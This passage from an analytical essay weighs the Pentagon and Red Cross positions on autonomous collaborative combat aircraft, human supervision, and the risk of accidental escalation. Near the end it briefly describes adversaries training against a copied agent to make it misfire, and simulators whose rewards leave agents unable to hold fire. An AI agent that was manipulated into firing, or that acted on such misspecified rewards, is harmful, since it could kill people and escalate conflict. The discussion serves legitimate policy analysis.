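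More time to decide doesn't always help. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide, and they authorised the shot based on information from that same system. A pilot who sees only a CCA's processed tracks would be in a similar position. An independent source, such as another aircraft's sensor, would help that pilot more than a few extra seconds.

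### Whether authorisation and testing are enough

The Pentagon's case is strongest in air combat. Enemy fighters are by nature military targets, they often fly far from civilians, and a pilot who selects a flight of enemy aircraft to attack has already made the most important decision. Missiles have homed in on targets without human control for decades. Commanders remain responsible under the law of war, whatever software they use. A US paper cited by the Congressional Research Service argues that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. An aircraft that needs human approval for every shot also cannot fire when the enemy jams its communications link.

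The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new, legally binding rules. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and a requirement for effective human supervision. The first ban might not cover a CCA built to attack aircraft, although enemy fighters have pilots. The second is a much greater problem for a learned agent, because its behaviour is hard to predict outside the conditions it was tested in.

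The Pentagon can answer that users don't need to predict every turn, only to know which targets the aircraft may attack, where and for how long. Conventional software can enforce much of that even if the learned policy is unpredictable. This answer is good for an agent that chooses only how to fight but poor for one that also chooses whom to fight, because software can't enforce limits on targets if the sensors can't distinguish a bomber from a decoy or an airliner.

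Critics also object that the US limits are only policy. An official can waive the review, and the president ordered a rewrite of the whole directive in 90 days. The Arms Control Association suggests that the 2023 update's clearer procedure could make autonomous weapons easier to approve. Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. Lawfare praised the update for balancing speed of adoption with safety. A treaty written for today's weapons could be out of date within a few years, and it would restrain only the states that joined and obeyed it. The US government opposes a ban, while about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for one.

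The Pentagon and the Red Cross want similar safeguards for an aircraft that attacks only the flight its pilot selected: a human choice of target, limits on time and area, and a way to stop the attack. They disagree most about an aircraft that selects new targets after its communications link fails. The Pentagon would allow this after a review that depends on tests against an adaptive enemy. Until such test results exist, even if only in secret, the Red Cross has the stronger argument on that case.

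### Accidental escalation

An error by an armed aircraft can also start or widen a conflict. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which American, Japanese, Chinese and North Korean forces all had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One wargame with invented systems can't show how likely such escalation is, but it does show one way it could happen, with machines on both sides exchanging fire before anyone has decided whether to fight.

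Uncrewed aircraft can also make a crisis easier to contain. When Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This supports sending uncrewed aircraft where they might be shot at, but it is less reassuring about using them to attack other aircraft, which may have people on board.

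Gallego's letter also warns that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident. The United States might then lose the right to use an ally's bases or airspace. An enemy with a copy of the agent could train an opponent in simulation to make the agent shoot at the wrong aircraft, and would need to succeed only once.

Combat tests in which every aircraft is either a friend or an enemy would not show whether an agent knows when to hold fire. In the months before a war, most of the aircraft a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) meets would be neither. A foreign fighter might fly close to test a reaction, or lock its radar on and then turn away, and a good pilot would usually hold fire. Published air combat simulators reward agents for position, kills and survival against opponents that are always hostile, so an agent trained in one never learns when to hold fire.
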